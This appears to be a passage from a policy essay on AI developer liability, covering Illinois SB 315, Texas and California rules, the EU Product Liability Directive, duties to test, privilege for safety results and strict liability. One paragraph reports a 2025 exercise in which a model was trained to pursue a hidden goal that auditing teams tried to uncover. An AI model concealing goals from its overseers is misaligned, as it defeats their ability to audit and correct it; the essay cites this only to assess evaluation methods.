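SB 3261 was still in committee on May 15, 2026, a week before its deadline, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026), and it does not appear to have passed either. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, had more success with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 (Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require annual outside audits starting a year later (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026)).

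The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has no liability shield. It leaves existing remedies in place but doesn't give victims a new right to sue. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

An annual audit reduces a company's control over what it learns about itself. The auditor must have access to all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. If a developer promised ten tests and ran seven, the auditor should notice, but the audit won't establish whether those ten tests were any good. Scott Wisor, a policy director at one of the groups that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework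 and still release something risky. The trade group TechNet made nearly the opposite objection, that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without established national standards. Both objections would be much weaker if there were good standards for the tests.

The reporting duty still depends partly on knowledge. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it happened. SB 3261 would have allowed 15 days after "discovering" the incident. The 72-hour rule is better because a company can't wait until it is certain, but a company that monitors less will learn fewer facts. The duty to follow a published framework also helps, since the framework must describe how the developer identifies incidents.

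### Texas, California and the European Union

Texas adopted one of the narrowest standards. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, mostly prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to do certain harmful things, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or discriminating against a protected group. A system's unequal effects alone do not prove intent to discriminate. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, and a company first gets 60 days to fix a violation.

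The Act also provides a defense for a company that discovers its violation through testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A Texas developer can therefore look for prohibited behavior without worrying that finding it will give the state the evidence to win a case against the company.

Because the Act requires intent, the defense adds little protection. A company that never tests its hiring software for bias hasn't intended to discriminate, so it is already safe under the Act. The defense would be much more useful if Texas attached it to a negligence rule. The defense also offers no protection against private suits or federal discrimination claims, in which test results could still be used, and it doesn't expressly require the company to correct what it found.

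California's rule against blaming an autonomous AI system prevents a developer from benefiting because it built something too unpredictable for anyone to control. Without the rule, a developer might prefer not to understand its system, since an unexplained failure would seem more autonomous. But the rule removes only that excuse. If a claim requires actual knowledge, the developer can still say that it didn't know.

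The EU's new Product Liability Directive moves much further away from knowledge standards. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone whom a defective product injures can recover from the manufacturer without proving fault. A manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but the test is the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product was on sale, not what the company happened to know. A developer gains nothing under this defense by remaining more ignorant than the rest of its field. (National governments may limit the defense.)

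The Directive also lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if a claimant presents a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. A developer that tests its product and hides the results therefore risks this presumption. A developer that never tested has no test results to disclose, but courts can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that the claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving one, or when the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

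The Directive's main weakness is that it doesn't cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. If an AI system in Europe attributed somebody else's eviction to Maria Lopez and she lost an apartment, she would usually have to sue under another law. People also can't recover more under the Directive than the manufacturer can pay.

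### Requiring tests and protecting their results

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest three remedies for the fear of creating evidence. A legislature could require developers to investigate and document risks, treat doing so as evidence that they took care, or replace negligence with strict liability for certain risks.

A legal duty to test is the most direct of these. A developer no longer has to weigh whether it is better off not knowing, because failing to test is itself a violation. The duty also protects careful developers from competitors that save money by testing less. But someone has to define what counts as a test. A detailed rule goes out of date quickly, and developers will tend to test for the dangers it lists and neglect others, as with the bicycle brakes in Polinsky and Shavell's discussion. Under a general rule, a developer could comply with a test as weak as the 20 easy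 questions. Enforcement also matters, as New York City's rarely posted hiring audits suggest.

Giving developers credit for testing has a similar problem. If any test earns credit, developers have an incentive to run the cheapest one. A court or regulator could instead ask whether the test method can find planted dangers, just as the screening company might plant false reports to test its checks. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. An evaluator's record in such exercises would be a better guide to a safety report's reliability than the number of tests the report lists, although a method that finds a planted danger won't necessarily find one nobody expected.

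Another approach is to let developers test freely and keep the results out of court. Other industries have precedents for this. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals send their analyses of medical errors to patient safety organizations without making those analyses available to plaintiffs. Congress has also barred the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits, so that its investigators can look for causes without deciding who pays. Federal courts don't let plaintiffs prove negligence by pointing to a repair made after an accident, partly to avoid discouraging repairs, but that rule generally doesn't protect the investigation that led to the repair.

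SB 315 provides much weaker protection. It exempts incident reports and unredacted audit reports from public-records requests, so a journalist or competitor can't get them from the state that way. But the exemption doesn't stop a plaintiff from demanding the same documents from the developer during a lawsuit, which matters more to a company worried about liability than public-records requests do.

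Stronger protection would make it harder for plaintiffs to get evidence. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, if OpenAI could withhold its flags and its employees' recommendations as confidential safety work, the families might be unable to establish whether executives overruled the safety team. A broad privilege would also tempt lawyers to label every embarrassing document a safety test. The hospital law limits its privilege by protecting the analysis but not the patient's medical record. A similar rule for developers could protect the tests and candid discussion of them while letting plaintiffs obtain evidence of the model's actual outputs, the complaints about it and the decision to release it.

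The protection could also expire if the developer did nothing about the result. Suppose a test shows that a model will explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. The developer could keep that result out of court if it blocked the answer before release, but not if it released the model unchanged. This rule would give the developer a reason both to run the test and to act on it. Courts would have to decide whether a partial fix was good enough, which could be difficult, but they already make such judgments in negligence cases.

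### Strict liability and harms too large to pay for

Under strict liability, a developer that avoids learning about dangers still pays for the harm. In the earlier example, it would pay $20 million on average without thorough testing and $9 million with it ($5 million for the tests and $4 million for the remaining harm), so it would test. A court wouldn't have to decide whether the tests were adequate, and the developer would have a reason to look for dangers that no regulator had thought of. Van der Merwe and colleagues think strict liability may be especially useful where negligence is hard to prove or where a negligence rule would discourage developers from collecting evidence.

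It doesn't remove every reason to avoid tests, because a victim still has to prove that the model contributed to the harm. A thief who steals someone's bank password with an AI-written phishing message will rarely mention the AI, so many victims won't know there is a developer to sue. A developer's own test, showing that its model wrote the same kind of message, could supply the missing evidence that the model was involved.

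Strict liability can also stop a developer from releasing something useful. Suppose the model in the example would create $100 million of value but earn its developer only $8 million, before $9 million in testing and liability costs. The developer would cancel the release, even though it would leave society $91 million better off. Under negligence, the developer would pay $5 million for the tests, owe nothing for the remaining harm and release the model. This is the best argument against strict liability for general-purpose AI, but it is much weaker where the developer can charge for most of the model's benefits.

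Harms larger than the developer's assets create the opposite problem. A developer with only $3 billion can't pay for a $20 billion disaster. Its expected liability is $3 million without the tests, while testing would raise its total expected cost to $5.6 million, so it skips them. In this example, testing saves the developer money only if it has more than $6.25 billion to lose. The biggest technology companies have far more than that, but no company could be relied on to pay for a pandemic, and a startup could pose much the same danger with much less to lose. Negligence liability has the same limit, since a bankrupt company can't pay those damages either.

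Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer that expects to pay $20 billion has a reason to demand the tests. But insurers normally cap what they will pay, and van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that they could price catastrophes that have no precedent. Weil has proposed that developers pay part of the bill in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that nearly became disasters. If one type of minor accident happens 50 times for every $1 trillion catastrophe, each minor accident would carry $20 billion in extra damages. This would give a company a reason to care about a disaster it could never pay for. But the proposal depends on courts making a reasonable guess at the ratio, and on smaller versions of the disaster happening first.

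Liability also leaves each company to act on its own estimate of the danger. If ten developers with similar models all try to judge the risk, the one that underestimates it most will be the most eager to release. Raising damages does little to deter a company that sincerely thinks it has no chance of having to pay them. Van der Merwe and colleagues would therefore require every developer of sufficiently powerful models to take certain precautions, however safe it believes its own models to be, and they regard liability as a supplement to such rules.
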